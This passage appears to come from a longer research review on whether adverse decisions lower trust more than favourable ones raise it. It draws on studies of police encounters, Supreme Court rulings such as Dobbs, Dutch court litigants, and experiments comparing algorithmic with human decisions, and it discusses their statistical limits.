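Poortinga and Pidgeon also identified what people considered most important for maintaining trust in the regulation of the technology, including labels on modified products, public consultation, a test that could detect modified ingredients, and legal liability for companies that caused damage. Several of these measures, like the citizens' board in Slovic's study, give outsiders a way to check on the people in charge or hold them liable, which reassuring news does not do.

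### Good and bad encounters with the police

In 2006 the criminologist Wesley Skogan compared people who had recently dealt with the police and people who had not. He used eight surveys from 1992 to 2003, covering six American cities, England and Wales, and St Petersburg in Russia. Respondents who had dealt with the police rated how polite, helpful and fair the officers had been. Everyone answered questions about their confidence in the police, such as how well officers prevented crime and whether they dealt with residents' concerns.

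People who rated their encounter badly had much less confidence in the police than people with no recent contact, while people who rated it well had only slightly more. After Skogan adjusted for respondents' social background, the negative coefficients were four to fourteen times as large as the positive ones, which were too small to distinguish from zero. His message for the police was "You can't win, you can just cut your losses." If these figures measured real changes in confidence, then by the fixed-step formula, a police force would lose public confidence overall once somewhere between 7% and 20% of encounters went badly.

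But each survey questioned people only once, and people who already distrust the police may be more likely to call an encounter bad. This can produce an asymmetry even when encounters don't change anyone's trust. Among 200 hypothetical residents, 100 have a trust score of 70 and 100 have a score of 40. Fifty from each group meet an officer, and nobody's trust changes. Ten of the 50 trusting residents and 30 of the 50 distrustful ones describe the encounter as bad.

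| Residents | Trusting (70) | Distrustful (40) | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Good contact | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Bad contact | 10 | 30 | 47.5 |

In a single survey, bad encounters would appear to lower trust by 7.5 points and good ones to raise it by 5. The apparent fall is larger only because there were fewer bad encounters, so distrustful people make up more of that group. More generally, if encounters don't change trust and the people who meet the police are otherwise typical, the ratio of the apparent fall to the apparent rise equals the number of good encounters divided by the number of bad ones. If 80% of encounters were rated as good, the ratio would be 4, the bottom of Skogan's range. A ratio of 14 would require 93% to be rated as good, so this mechanism could explain all of the asymmetry in some places and only part of it in others.

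Prior attitudes affect how people rate encounters with the police. In an Australian survey of people questioned in 2007 and again in 2009, each extra unit of trust in police fairness in 2007 was associated with 39% lower odds of later rating the handling of an encounter as bad rather than neutral. A similar survey in sixteen English neighbourhoods found that people with a poor opinion of the police were more likely to report a bad encounter afterwards, but people with a good opinion were not more likely to report a good one.

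The size of the asymmetry also depends on which opinions of the police count as "confidence". Bradford, Jackson and Stanko (2009), in *Contact and confidence*, tested Skogan's finding on a London survey from 2005 and 2006 and analysed these opinions separately. Good and bad encounters differed greatly in how strongly they were associated with views of police effectiveness, but less so with views of police fairness. Skogan's questions focused more on effectiveness, which may partly explain his result.

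Skogan found a larger asymmetry when the police had started the encounter, as in a street stop, than when the citizen had, and so did Bradford and colleagues. A patient who requests an injection or a traveller who applies for a visa has also started the process, so street stops may be a poor guide to how they would react. But calls to the police differ from these requests too, because most callers are not asking for something that the police can refuse under written rules.

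### Experiments and repeated surveys

An experiment can avoid the problem of prior attitudes by randomly assigning people to good and bad encounters. Maguire and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the relative impact of positive and negative encounters with police*, showed 266 people one of three videos of a staged traffic stop. The officer treated the driver fairly and respectfully in one, unfairly in another, and neutrally in the third, which served as a common baseline. The viewers then rated their trust in the police, their willingness to cooperate and their obligation to obey.

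Compared with the neutral video, the fair officer improved these ratings and the unfair officer lowered them. The fair officer tended to have the smaller effect, so the experiment supports a moderate asymmetry rather than Skogan's claim that the police can't win. Both videos affected opinions of the officer much more than opinions of the police in general. The sample was too small to detect small effects, so the comparison is least certain for opinions of the police in general, which matter most to an institution. The viewers were also onlookers who had not been stopped or fined themselves.

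The Australian survey asked people about their own encounters with the police. In 2007, 2,120 adults returned a postal questionnaire, and 1,190 of them answered again in 2009. Of these, 440 reported contact with the police in the previous twelve months, and they rated both how the officers had handled the encounter and how favourable the result had been. The analysts estimated how far each group's attitudes in 2009 differed from those of people with no contact, after adjusting for everyone's answers in 2007.

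The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

| | Trust in police fairness | Trust in police effectiveness | Duty to obey the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good handling | +0.52 | No clear change | +0.72 |
| Bad handling | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Favourable result | +0.27 | No clear change | +0.58 |
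| Unfavourable result | −0.37 | −0.54 | −0.28 |

Only trust in effectiveness followed Skogan's pattern, falling after bad encounters without clearly rising after good ones. The analysts considered the effects on trust in fairness symmetrical because the margins of error overlapped. Good encounters raised duty to obey by two to four times as much as bad ones lowered it, the opposite of what Skogan's work had led researchers to expect.

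These results depend heavily on what counted as a good encounter. A statistical model sorted the ratings into groups, and the good group consisted mostly of people who had ticked "strongly agree" for almost every favourable statement. People who mostly ticked "agree" went into a neutral group, and those who mostly chose anything lower, including "neither agree nor disagree", went into the bad group. By this standard only 9% of encounters, roughly 40 people, were well handled, and 54% were badly handled. The study therefore compared the very best encounters with many that were merely lukewarm. This is the opposite of the imbalance in Slovic's list, which probably paired extreme bad news with mild good news.

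The analysts argued that Australians generally trust the police and expect decent treatment, so an encounter that goes as expected should count as neutral. That is reasonable, but the survey didn't measure what people had expected. The estimates are also imprecise because the good-handling group had about 40 people, and overlapping margins of error don't show that two effects are equal. The no-contact group would also have included anyone who met the police in the first year after the 2007 survey but not in the second.

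The English neighbourhood survey also measured trust in police effectiveness before and after encounters. Good and bad encounters had effects of fairly similar size when residents had contacted the police themselves. The effects were strongly asymmetrical after police stops and among crime victims. Victims usually contact the police themselves, so the asymmetry can't be explained only by who starts the encounter. Perhaps people lose most trust when a lot is at stake for them, but the survey wasn't designed to test that.

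Studies that survey the same people repeatedly can compare each person with their earlier self, so traits that stay constant can't explain the changes they find. *Asymmetry in process-based model relationships* (2021) did this with adolescents whom courts had found responsible for offences. The researchers added up each person's improvements and declines in perceived fair treatment separately, then estimated how each total affected legitimacy, the belief that the police are entitled to their power. Improvements and declines had equal effects when the adolescents rated police fairness in general. The effects were unequal when they rated their own encounters, but fair treatment still increased legitimacy.

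The equal effects for general ratings are hard to interpret. People's views of how fairly the police behave overall are close to their views of whether the police deserve their power, and both may change together for reasons unrelated to any encounter. Ratings of particular encounters are more relevant to a person who has just received a decision.

*Is updating racialized?* (2026) covers eleven rounds of interviews with young offenders in Pathways to Desistance, a long-running American study. Disrespectful treatment by the police lowered perceived legitimacy among Black, White and Hispanic respondents. Respectful treatment raised it among Hispanic respondents but had no statistically clear effect among the other two groups.

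The researchers connect the overall pattern with loss aversion and suggest that Black Americans' accumulated experience makes it harder for the police to build trust. This explanation fits confirmation of prior attitudes better than the no-bias benchmark, which predicts that respect should have the most effect on people who expected disrespect. The same explanation doesn't work for White respondents if they expected respect, since respect may have given them no new information. The two groups could therefore show the same flat response for opposite reasons, and only a measure of their expectations would show whether they do.

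### Bad treatment is not the same as a bad result

Most police research is about how officers treated people, which is separate from whether the decision was adverse. A courteous officer can still issue a ticket. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) combined 123 studies of procedural fairness, with 200,966 participants in total. Procedural fairness is how fair people consider the way an authority treats them and reaches its decisions, apart from the result. People who thought the police were procedurally fair also tended to think them legitimate. But a correlation gives one slope for the whole range of opinion, so it can't show whether unfairness lowers legitimacy more than fairness raises it.

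Tyler and Fagan (2008), in *Legitimacy and Cooperation*, tried to separate the effects of treatment and results. They interviewed New Yorkers twice and looked at those who had dealt with the police in between. People who had experienced fair procedures came to regard the police as more legitimate, whether or not the result had favoured them. If this holds for AI decision-makers, a careful and respectful refusal could leave trust intact or even increase it. But they left people with no police contact out of this analysis, so it can't show whether bad experiences affect views of the police more than good ones do.

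In these interviews, the same person also rated both the treatment and the police, and an angry person may rate both low. *Citizens' Subjective Experience and Police Action* (Worden and McLean, 2017) compared trained observers' assessments of how officers behaved with what the citizens thought of the encounter. Fair behaviour improved citizens' judgments of procedural fairness only slightly. Unfair behaviour lowered them more, but the overall effect was still modest. Being searched, by contrast, had a strongly negative effect on how people experienced the encounter, although consenting to the search largely cancelled it.

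Citizens judged the officers more generously than the observers did, so Worden and McLean don't attribute this asymmetry to negativity bias. The asymmetry could arise because people start by giving officers the benefit of the doubt, so good behaviour confirms what they already assumed and only clearly unfair behaviour changes their judgment.

The Australian survey is closer to the case of an adverse ruling because respondents rated the result separately from the handling. In the table above, an unfavourable result was associated with a slightly larger drop in trust in police fairness than bad handling was. But the analysts estimated the two effects in separate models, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.66, so each estimate may include some of the other's effect. When they included both ratings in a further analysis of people who had met the police, only handling predicted trust in fairness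 (0.37 standard deviations), and only the result predicted trust in effectiveness (0.27) and duty to obey (0.17).

An unfavourable result seems to have made Australians doubt the competence of the police more than their fairness. The effect was weaker among people who already thought the police effective, perhaps because their opinion rested on longer experience, though they may also have explained the disappointment away. The combined analysis used one slope for good and bad results, so the evidence that bad results affect trust more than good ones comes from the separate models. In those, trust in effectiveness fell by 0.54 after a bad result and did not clearly rise after a good one.

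That is the closest evidence in the police research on the effect of a refusal, but it may overstate how much a correct adverse ruling affects trust. Catching burglars is part of the police's job, so a victim whose burglar goes free has some reason to think them less effective. A Medicare reviewer's job is to apply the coverage rules, so a patient whose request breaks those rules has no such reason to think less of the reviewer after a refusal. The survey can't show whether patients would see it that way, because it recorded how favourable people found the result and not whether the police had made the right decision.

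## How rulings change trust in courts

Judges, like Medicare reviewers, decide claims by applying rules to facts, and most judgments disappoint somebody. Yet the US Supreme Court, the subject of most research on rulings and trust, kept the support of both Republicans and Democrats for decades, even after it settled the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*. If losing lowered trust much more than winning raised it, and nothing repaired the damage, courts should have lost public support long ago.

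### Specific and diffuse support

In 1965 the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of public support. Specific support is approval of an institution because of its recent decisions. Diffuse support is loyalty to an institution that does not depend on liking its latest decisions. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, compare diffuse support to a sports fan's loyalty, which survives a bad season but perhaps not a long run of them.

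Surveys usually measure specific support by asking how well the Court does its job, and diffuse support by asking whether it should keep its powers. A voter who is furious about an abortion ruling may think less of the Court's work but still oppose a law that takes abortion cases away from it. Diffuse support could therefore mean that disliked rulings do a court little harm, even if they lower specific support much more than welcome rulings raise it.

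Diffuse support isn't quite the same as trust. People who don't expect the Court's next ruling to be competent or honest may still want the Court to keep its powers because they like the alternatives even less.

Positivity theory, which James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira proposed in 2009, offers a reason why people might stay loyal to a court after a ruling they dislike. A controversial ruling draws attention to the Court, and the news coverage shows the judges' robes, the bench and the temple-like marble building. According to *Public Opinion*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, these symbols lead viewers to see the Court as separate from regular politics. Coverage of a ruling they dislike therefore also gives them some reassurance. In *Post-Dobbs, Supreme Court's legitimacy at risk*, a WashU news article, Gibson said that because of these symbols, adverse rulings have "little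 if any impact on institutional legitimacy" for most Americans.

The theory fits the finding that the Court has strong support among people who know something about its role and value the rule of law. But people who already like the Court may also take more interest in it.

Jeffery Mondak and Shannon Smithey suggested a slower process in 1997, called values-based regeneration. Support falls after a disliked ruling, but then memories fade, and people who value democracy go back to supporting one of its main institutions. Support should barely fall if symbols protect the Court, but it should fall and then recover if democratic values restore support. In that second case, a survey in the week after a ruling would exaggerate the lasting damage.

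### Do disliked rulings cost more than welcome ones earn?

Mondak and Smithey also argued that negative reactions affect support for the Court more than positive reactions do. Researchers often cite two other studies for the same idea: Grosskopf and Mondak's *Do Attitudes Toward Specific Supreme Court Decisions Matter?* (1998), about the rulings in *Webster* (on abortion) and *Texas v. Johnson* (on flag burning), and Christenson and Glick's *Reassessing the Supreme Court* (2019). Fontana and Krewson's *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* (2022) describes both as observational research in which negativity bias plays an important role. Observational studies of the Court have the same weakness as the research on the police. People who distrust the Court may be quicker to dislike its decisions, so some of the apparent damage may have existed before the ruling.

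Fontana and Krewson ran an experiment instead. In February 2020 the polling company YouGov recruited a sample that matched the American adult population on age, gender, race, income and region. A randomly chosen 281 people read that the Supreme Court had, a few hours earlier, upheld affirmative action, the practice of considering race as one factor in university admissions. The notice gave no legal reasons. A control group of 285 people read nothing about a ruling, which gave the researchers a common baseline. Everyone then answered four questions about the Court:

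- whether it decides cases on legal merits or political views;
- whether it understands the problems of the respondent's community;
- how much a presidential candidate's choice of justices matters to the respondent's vote;
- whether its right to decide certain controversial issues should shrink.

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to oppose affirmative action. Republicans who read about the ruling were less likely than those in the control group to think that the Court follows the law or understands their community, and more likely to link their presidential vote to the Court. Among Democrats, reading about the ruling increased support for affirmative action but did not improve opinions of the Court.

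Fontana and Krewson took this as considerable support for negativity bias. But the article reports no test of whether the change among Republicans was larger than the change among Democrats. It shows only that the Republican change was statistically distinguishable from zero and the Democratic change was not, which is much weaker evidence. Suppose Republicans' ratings fell by 0.40 points and Democrats' rose by 0.20, each with a margin of error of 0.30. Only the fall would be statistically significant. But the difference in size is 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.42, so the two changes could easily be equal in size. The experiment also had few people for such a comparison. Splitting its 566 respondents by party and experimental group leaves an average of at most about 140 in each subgroup.

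The results for the whole sample are better evidence of asymmetry, because average opinions of the Court worsened on three of the four questions. If equal numbers of people had welcomed and disliked the ruling, and had reacted equally strongly, the average would not have moved. The drop does not show asymmetry if more people disliked the ruling than welcomed it, which is possible because party is only a rough guide to opinion on affirmative action. Democrats who opposed the policy could also have cancelled out a rise in opinion of the Court among Democrats who supported it.

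The questions may have given people who liked the ruling little chance to show it. A Democrat could be delighted by the ruling and still think the justices had voted on political grounds. It is also unclear whether people who link their presidential vote to the Court have lost trust in it, since those who like a ruling may want more justices of the same kind.

Even a proven difference in size between the winners' and losers' changes in trust would not have to reflect bias. If an unbiased person's trust would end up 20 points higher after a win than after a loss, and they put the chance of winning at *p*, a loss lowers their trust by 20 × *p* and a win raises it by 20 × (1 − *p*). If both sides agree that Republicans have a 70% chance of winning, a Republican defeat lowers Republicans' trust by 14 points and raises Democrats' by 14. But if each side gives itself a 70% chance, the losers' trust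 falls by 14 points and the winners' rises by only 6. So without bias, two sides awaiting the same ruling would show equal changes if they agreed about the odds, and a fall larger than the rise if both were overconfident. Fontana and Krewson did not measure expectations.

In ordinary lawsuits too, parties who agree about the likely result have less reason to go to trial, so judges may often decide cases in which both sides expect to win.

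Only the question about the Court's right to decide controversial issues came close to measuring diffuse support, and the ruling had no statistically clear effect on the answers. The experiment therefore fits the idea that a disliked ruling harms a court's image sooner than it harms people's willingness to let the court rule, although with such a small sample it could have missed a modest effect.

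### Whether the damage reaches diffuse support

Political scientists disagree about how much specific support affects diffuse support. Gibson and Michael Nelson have argued that the two are largely independent, because loyalty to the Court comes from democratic values rather than satisfaction with its rulings. Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued in 2013 that people compare rulings with their own ideology and update their trust accordingly. Logan Strother and Shana Gadarian argue that trust depends on whether people see a ruling as fair or as political.

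Nelson and Tucker's *The Stability of the U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy* (2021) supports the view that rulings have little effect on trust in the Court. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How the Supreme Court Shapes and Is Shaped by Its Public Support*, Nelson said that support for the Court is relatively stable and that most people's negative reactions to decisions do not last.

However, average trust can stay stable even when people react to rulings. If one ruling lowers trust among liberals and raises it among conservatives, and the next does the reverse, the changes could offset each other. Davis and Hitt argue that in the decades after the civil rights era, party loyalty had little effect on diffuse support because the Court's rulings helped each party only occasionally.

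Stable support is harder to reconcile with a permanent asymmetry between the effects of wins and losses. Under the fixed-step formula, people who won half the time would have steadily lost diffuse support. Overall support held up, so either the effects of losses faded faster than those of wins, or most of the asymmetry stayed in specific support.

Fontana and Krewson suggest two reasons why the Court can keep public support despite a negativity bias. Its rulings usually match public preferences, so most people win more often than they lose, and democratic values can restore support if enough time passes between controversial decisions. They also cite work by Damarys Canache, Mondak and others suggesting that negativity bias varies from person to person, and that people are mildly positive unless they receive a strong negative signal. Most rulings attract little attention and would not send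 such a signal.

### What happened after Dobbs

Only Republicans were likely to dislike the ruling in Fontana and Krewson's experiment, so the researchers could not say whether Democrats would react in the same way. In June 2022 the Supreme Court gave Democrats a major defeat in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion about half a century earlier. In the survey that WashU's article describes, 62% of Americans disapproved of the ruling and 38% supported it.

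In *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, Gibson (2024) compared five surveys from before and after *Dobbs*. Each survey included three questions about diffuse support. The table gives the share of respondents who answered none of them in the Court's favour.

| Survey | No supportive answers |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022, just after *Dobbs* | 45.0% |
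| February 2023 | 40.7% |

Diffuse support for the Court fell and had not clearly recovered eight months after the ruling. It rose slightly between the last two surveys, but that change could be due to chance. The Court still had its robes and marble building, so the symbols described by positivity theory don't always protect its support. However, each survey questioned different people, and the surveys on either side of the ruling were sixteen months apart, so other events may have contributed to the fall.

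Average support can fall after an unpopular ruling even when each person who approves gains as much support as each person who disapproves loses, so the fall does not demonstrate a trust asymmetry either. If everyone who disapproved of *Dobbs* lost one point of support and everyone who approved gained one, the average would drop by 0.24 points, because 62% disapproved. For the average to stay level, each person who approved would have had to gain about 1.6 times as much as each person who disapproved lost.

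Gibson also found that in 2023, among people who knew a lot about *Dobbs*, those who fully approved of the ruling scored 0.23 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of diffuse support for the Court than those who fully disapproved. The link between opinion of the ruling and support for the Court depended far less on how much people knew than it had in 2022, and it was no longer statistically clear once Gibson accounted for ideology, party and other views of the Court. He had expected something like this, because a ruling may change people's general opinion of the Court and they may eventually forget what changed it. Low support can therefore outlast the anger that caused it, and a survey limited to opinions of the ruling may miss the loss of support.

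Support for the rule of law was a much stronger predictor. Adding it and two other democratic values to Gibson's analysis raised the share of variation in diffuse support that it explained from 26% to 44%. Ideological closeness to the Court, which is central to Bartels and Johnston's account, had a small effect. Gibson considers the link with democratic values a possible sign that support was regenerating. A single survey can't confirm that, since people with strong democratic values may have supported the Court all along.

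Davis and Hitt give another reason for caution about regeneration. In their data, people who valued the rule of law in the abstract had more diffuse support for the Court, but those who showed concern for it when judging recent overreach by the executive branch had less support. If people think the Court has failed to defend the rule of law, their commitment to that principle could make them less loyal to the Court.

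Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so they can track individual changes that Gibson's surveys could not. *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?*, a 2024 study led by Matthew Levendusky, used eight waves of panel data and 18 national surveys from two decades. It found little sign of a party split in the earlier years but a clear one in 2022 and 2023 that extended to trust in the Court and its legitimacy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Politicians in Robes*, Levendusky dated the change to *Dobbs* and said there was no real evidence of polarisation before it.

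Two new national surveys in Davis and Hitt's 2026 book show that Republicans still consistently report more diffuse support than Democrats. Davis and Hitt argue that when a court keeps ruling for one side, the other side's disappointments accumulate, and its falling specific support can wear down its diffuse support. But they think enough support probably remains to prevent major reform of the Court.

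A party split in trust is a winner–loser gap, so it can't show by itself which side's trust changed more. Gibson's averages fell, so Republicans' gains are unlikely to explain the whole split, but neither result establishes that each Democrat lost more trust than each Republican gained. A direct test would follow the same people over time, compare changes in trust between those who disliked *Dobbs* and those who welcomed it, and account for how surprised each group was.

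Disappointment with abortion rulings seems to have damaged trust in state top courts less than trust in the US Supreme Court. *Devolving Dobbs* (2025) found that, after the Supreme Court's decision, specific support for state top courts changed but diffuse support did not. This is what Gibson and Nelson's account predicts. *Dobbs* itself may have had a different effect because it removed a long-established right and came from a court that many Democrats had already begun to see as partisan.

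### People with a case of their own

Nearly everyone in these studies was an onlooker. Someone who has just lost a benefits appeal has more at stake than someone reading about an affirmative action ruling, and has also seen how the judge behaved. In 2015, Hilke Grootelaar approached 827 people waiting for hearings at a Dutch district court, and 483 agreed to take part. *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges* (Grootelaar and van den Bos, 2018) reports how these litigants rated their judges after the hearings.

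Some of the litigants were appealing against motoring fines of between €23 and €400, some faced criminal charges that carried at most six months in prison, and others were challenging decisions by public authorities, mostly about social security. The last group is the closest to the refused Medicare patient. After the hearing, litigants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the procedure had been, how favourable the outcome was and how much they trusted "this judge". Average trust was 5.31.

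Among the 241 litigants who knew their result and answered all the relevant questions, perceived fairness predicted trust much better than the outcome did. Fairness alone accounted for about 59% of the variation in trust, and adding the outcome raised this only to 62%. Fair treatment also seems to soften the effect of losing. Among litigants who gave fairly low fairness ratings, those with a clearly favourable outcome trusted the judge roughly 0.9 points more than those with a clearly unfavourable one, compared with a difference of about 0.4 points among those who gave high ratings.

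This pattern came from the motoring cases, where each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.80 points more trust when the outcome was unfavourable, but only 0.20 points more when it was favourable. The criminal cases showed no such difference. Grootelaar and van den Bos suggest that defendants who feel a judge is evaluating them care about fair treatment whatever the result. In the social security cases, too few litigants had received their result for a reliable estimate.

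Similar questions partly explain the size of the link between fairness and trust. The fairness scale asked whether the judge was competent, which is part of what trust means, and the trust scale asked whether the judge had made the right decision. Grootelaar and van den Bos found that the answers fitted two separate concepts better than one, but the two still had a correlation of 0.79. Nobody checked which rulings were correct, and the outcome scale mixed "I have the feeling I won this case" with "I find this outcome fair", although splitting it did not change the results.

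These correlations don't show whether losing lowered trust more than winning raised it, because litigants didn't rate the judge before the hearing. The 186 people who had not yet learned their result serve as a rough neutral comparison group. Those who knew their result rated it 4.16 on average, close to the middle of the scale, so a strong asymmetry should have left them with less trust than the people still waiting. The correlation between knowing the result and trusting the judge was zero, although a small difference appeared after the researchers adjusted for perceived fairness. This is only mild evidence against a large asymmetry, because most of the people still waiting had challenged a public authority, while most of the others had motoring or criminal cases.

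Administrative judges in the Netherlands usually rule in writing about six weeks after the hearing. This delay would allow a better test, because researchers could measure trust after a litigant has met the judge but before the result arrives, and again afterwards. Any change would reflect the ruling and not the judge's manner. Grootelaar and van den Bos telephoned some litigants two weeks after the ruling, but only 51 of them were in administrative cases, too few to estimate reliably even how fairness and outcome combine to affect trust.

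### Trust in one judge and support for the courts

A litigant can lose faith in a judge without losing faith in the courts, because one case gives them far more information about the judge. Suppose a litigant expects both the judge and the court system to be right 80% of the time. Their belief about the judge is tentative, Beta(4, 1), and their belief about the system is firm, Beta(80, 20). If they think the ruling is a mistake, their estimate for the judge falls from 0.80 to 0.67, while their estimate for the system falls only to 0.79. A study of a few hundred people could easily detect the first change and miss the second. The staged traffic stops likewise affected opinions of the officer more than opinions of the police in general.

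Trust in a judge and trust in the court system can move in opposite directions. A claimant who loses, then wins on appeal, may think less of the first judge and more of the system that corrected the mistake. Someone who had a fair hearing may still trust their local judge but lose faith in the courts after a Supreme Court ruling on abortion. Diffuse support for the courts also rests partly on democratic values, which the result of a parking appeal is unlikely to change.

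Repeated defeats before different judges should reduce trust in the courts more than trust in any one judge. A litigant who loses five cases before five judges has one bad result to hold against each judge but five to hold against the courts. Dutch litigants with earlier court experience trusted their current judge slightly less than first-time litigants did, and perceived fairness mattered more to them, although people who end up in court repeatedly may differ from others in many ways. Separating the decision-maker from the system is much harder when the same software decides every case than when many judges share the work.

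## Winning and losing before an algorithm or a human

Most experiments on AI decisions share one design. Each participant receives a decision, such as the reply to a loan application, or imagines receiving one. Researchers randomly vary whether the decision is favourable or adverse and whether it is attributed to a human or an AI, and they keep everything else the same. Random assignment avoids the problem of prior attitudes in Skogan's police surveys.

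### What four groups can show

Suppose such an experiment produces these average trust ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Decider | Approved | Refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| AI | 62 | 50 | 56 |
| Average | 66 | 50 | |

The main effect of outcome is the difference between the averages for approved and refused people, which is 16 points in this table. The main effect of the decider is the difference between the human and AI averages, which is 4 points. An interaction means the effect of the outcome depends on who decided. Approved and refused people differ by 20 points when a human decides and by 12 when an AI does, so the interaction is 8 points.

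None of these figures measures a trust asymmetry. The main effect of outcome is just the winner–loser gap. The interaction looks more useful, because it seems to say that AI refusals do no extra damage while AI approvals earn less. But the baselines are still missing. Suppose trust in the human starts at 60. The conclusion about the AI then depends on where trust in the AI starts:

| Trust before any result | Rise after approval | Fall after refusal |
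|---|---|---|
| Human, 60 | 10 | 10 |
| AI, if it also starts at 60 | 2 | 10 |
| AI, if it starts at 52 | 10 | 2 |

So the same four averages could come from an AI that loses five times as much trust when it refuses people as it gains when it approves them, or from an AI that gains five times as much as it loses.

People may trust AI less than humans even before they know the outcome. *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* (Demirdag, 2022) reports five studies with 2,535 participants, in which people trusted algorithmic decisions less than human ones, apparently because they found it harder to see how an algorithm reaches a decision. In four further studies with 3,121 participants, people considered algorithms less biased than humans but generally still trusted human decisions more. If some of this distrust exists before anyone wins or loses, an experiment with only four groups will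 understate how much AI approvals raise trust.

### A failed test and a biased algorithm

In an early experiment, reported in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for pay. MTurk gives some workers a "Master" qualification, which opens up tasks that usually pay better. In early 2019, 579 American workers read about an algorithm that would supposedly decide who deserved the qualification, then submitted their worker IDs and learned whether they had passed. The researchers actually chose the results at random, as they explained afterwards.

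The workers had also seen a table of the algorithm's error rates by gender, age and race. Some saw rates between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. Others saw rates that differed widely, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. After learning their result, everyone answered six questions about the fairness of the process, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Workers who failed rated the process 1.04 points lower than workers who passed. Seeing the unequal error rates lowered ratings by 0.41 points. When the researchers analysed both together, a worker's own result had about 2.6 times as much effect as evidence that the algorithm made four times as many mistakes about women as about men. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a table showing different error rates could have changed this ratio.

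The 1.04 points are the gap in perceived fairness between winners and losers. Nobody rated the process without getting a result, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from winning and how much from losing. However, the researchers asked workers beforehand whether they expected to pass, which few others have done, and 426 of the 579 said yes. If everyone had put their chance of passing at 74%, and fairness ratings followed the no-bias benchmark, losers' ratings would fall by 0.77 and winners' would rise by 0.27, so a fall almost three times the rise would not require negativity bias. This is only an illustration, because 74% of people answering yes doesn't mean that each person was 74% sure.

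Workers who expected to fail and did gave the lowest ratings. They may have started with a poor opinion of the algorithm, since workers who expected to fail gave ratings about 0.7 points lower whatever their result. One woman over 54 wrote that her age and sex put her at a disadvantage with the system. Surprise could still drive the reaction to the result, even though these workers were not surprised to fail.

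The result greatly affected the ratings of workers without a bachelor's degree but hardly affected those of the 70 workers with more than a bachelor's degree. Ratings did not clearly differ between workers who read that MTurk staff would consider each of the algorithm's decisions individually and those who read that the algorithm had the final say. Wang and colleagues suspect that some workers may not have believed these descriptions.

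### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

Wang and colleagues did not include a human decision-maker for comparison. Marketing researchers have repeatedly compared the two, and they usually explain their results by attribution, or what people think caused an outcome.

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of people whose applications were accepted or rejected. People reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human. Who made the decision mattered less for rejections. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?* describes interviews and a survey in which most managers predicted the reverse, that customers would mind being rejected by an algorithm but would not care who accepted them.

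Yalcin and colleagues' explanation is that people like to credit themselves for a success, and find this easier when a human has judged them. After a rejection, people look for a cause outside themselves, and they can find one whether a human or an algorithm decided. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*, Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, said that rejected customers blame the decision-maker "no matter who or what made the decision", though they use different strategies.

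If people initially trust an algorithm and a human equally, this explanation implies that trust in the algorithm would rise less after a favourable decision and fall by a similar amount after an adverse one. The fall would then be larger relative to the rise for the algorithm than for the human, as in the second row of the table of starting points. But if trust in the algorithm starts lower, the same reactions could mean that its rejections reduce trust less than a human's do.

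The studies mainly measured what customers thought of the company, according to Rotterdam School of Management's account of the research. An applicant accepted by a loan officer may like the bank more because a person read the application, without trusting the officer's judgment any more than before. The distinction matters because taking credit for a success could affect liking and trust differently. A successful applicant who thinks "I earned this" feels good, and may like the bank more as a result. But the same applicant may also think that any competent decider would have said yes, and so see little reason to trust this one more.

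The explanation also fits some decisions better than others. Acceptance by a selective dating app is a compliment, which may mean more from a person. Approval for a spinal injection means only that the patient's medical record meets the rules. Patients can't take much pride in that, so an AI that approves their requests may lose less credit than one that admits them to a club.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, studied offers instead of applications. People responded better to an AI than to a human when the offer was worse than they expected, and the reverse was true when it was better. In the researchers' example, a customer takes an Uber into town and finds that the return trip costs three times as much. The customer is more likely to buy the ride, more satisfied and more willing to use Uber again if an AI set the price than if a human did. The effect reverses when the price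 is unexpectedly low.

Their explanation is that people see greed in a person who triples a price and kindness in one who cuts it, but don't usually think of a machine as selfish or generous. People therefore blame a machine less for a bad offer and feel less grateful to it for a good one. Consistent with this, making a robot look more human increased the credit it got for a good offer.

If this explanation applies to trust, trust should rise and fall less for an AI than for a human. The asymmetry should also be smaller for an AI if bad motives matter more than good ones. Suppose judgments of competence raise trust by 4 points after good news and lower it by 4 after bad news. If kindness adds another 3 points and selfishness removes another 9, trust in a human rises by 7 and falls by 13. Trust in an AI with no apparent motives would rise and fall by the same 4 points. If good and bad motives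 mattered equally, there would be no asymmetry for either. Skowronski and Carlston argue that one dishonest act reveals more than one honest act, which suggests that selfishness would weigh more than kindness and the asymmetry would be smaller for an AI.

Price offers make customers think about the seller's motives because the seller gains whatever the customer loses. A clinician who refuses a patient an injection does not obviously gain from the refusal, although the patient may suspect that the review company does.

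Yalcin and colleagues agree with Garvey and colleagues that AI gets less credit for good news, but the two teams disagree about bad news. The type of request may partly explain the disagreement. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in FinTech decisions* (2023) reports two experiments with 503 customers of financial technology firms. Applicants for personal loans were more satisfied with a rejection when it came from an AI, but reactions to AI and human decisions varied with the type of credit. So even within lending, a result for one product may not apply to another.

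### Seminar topics at a German university

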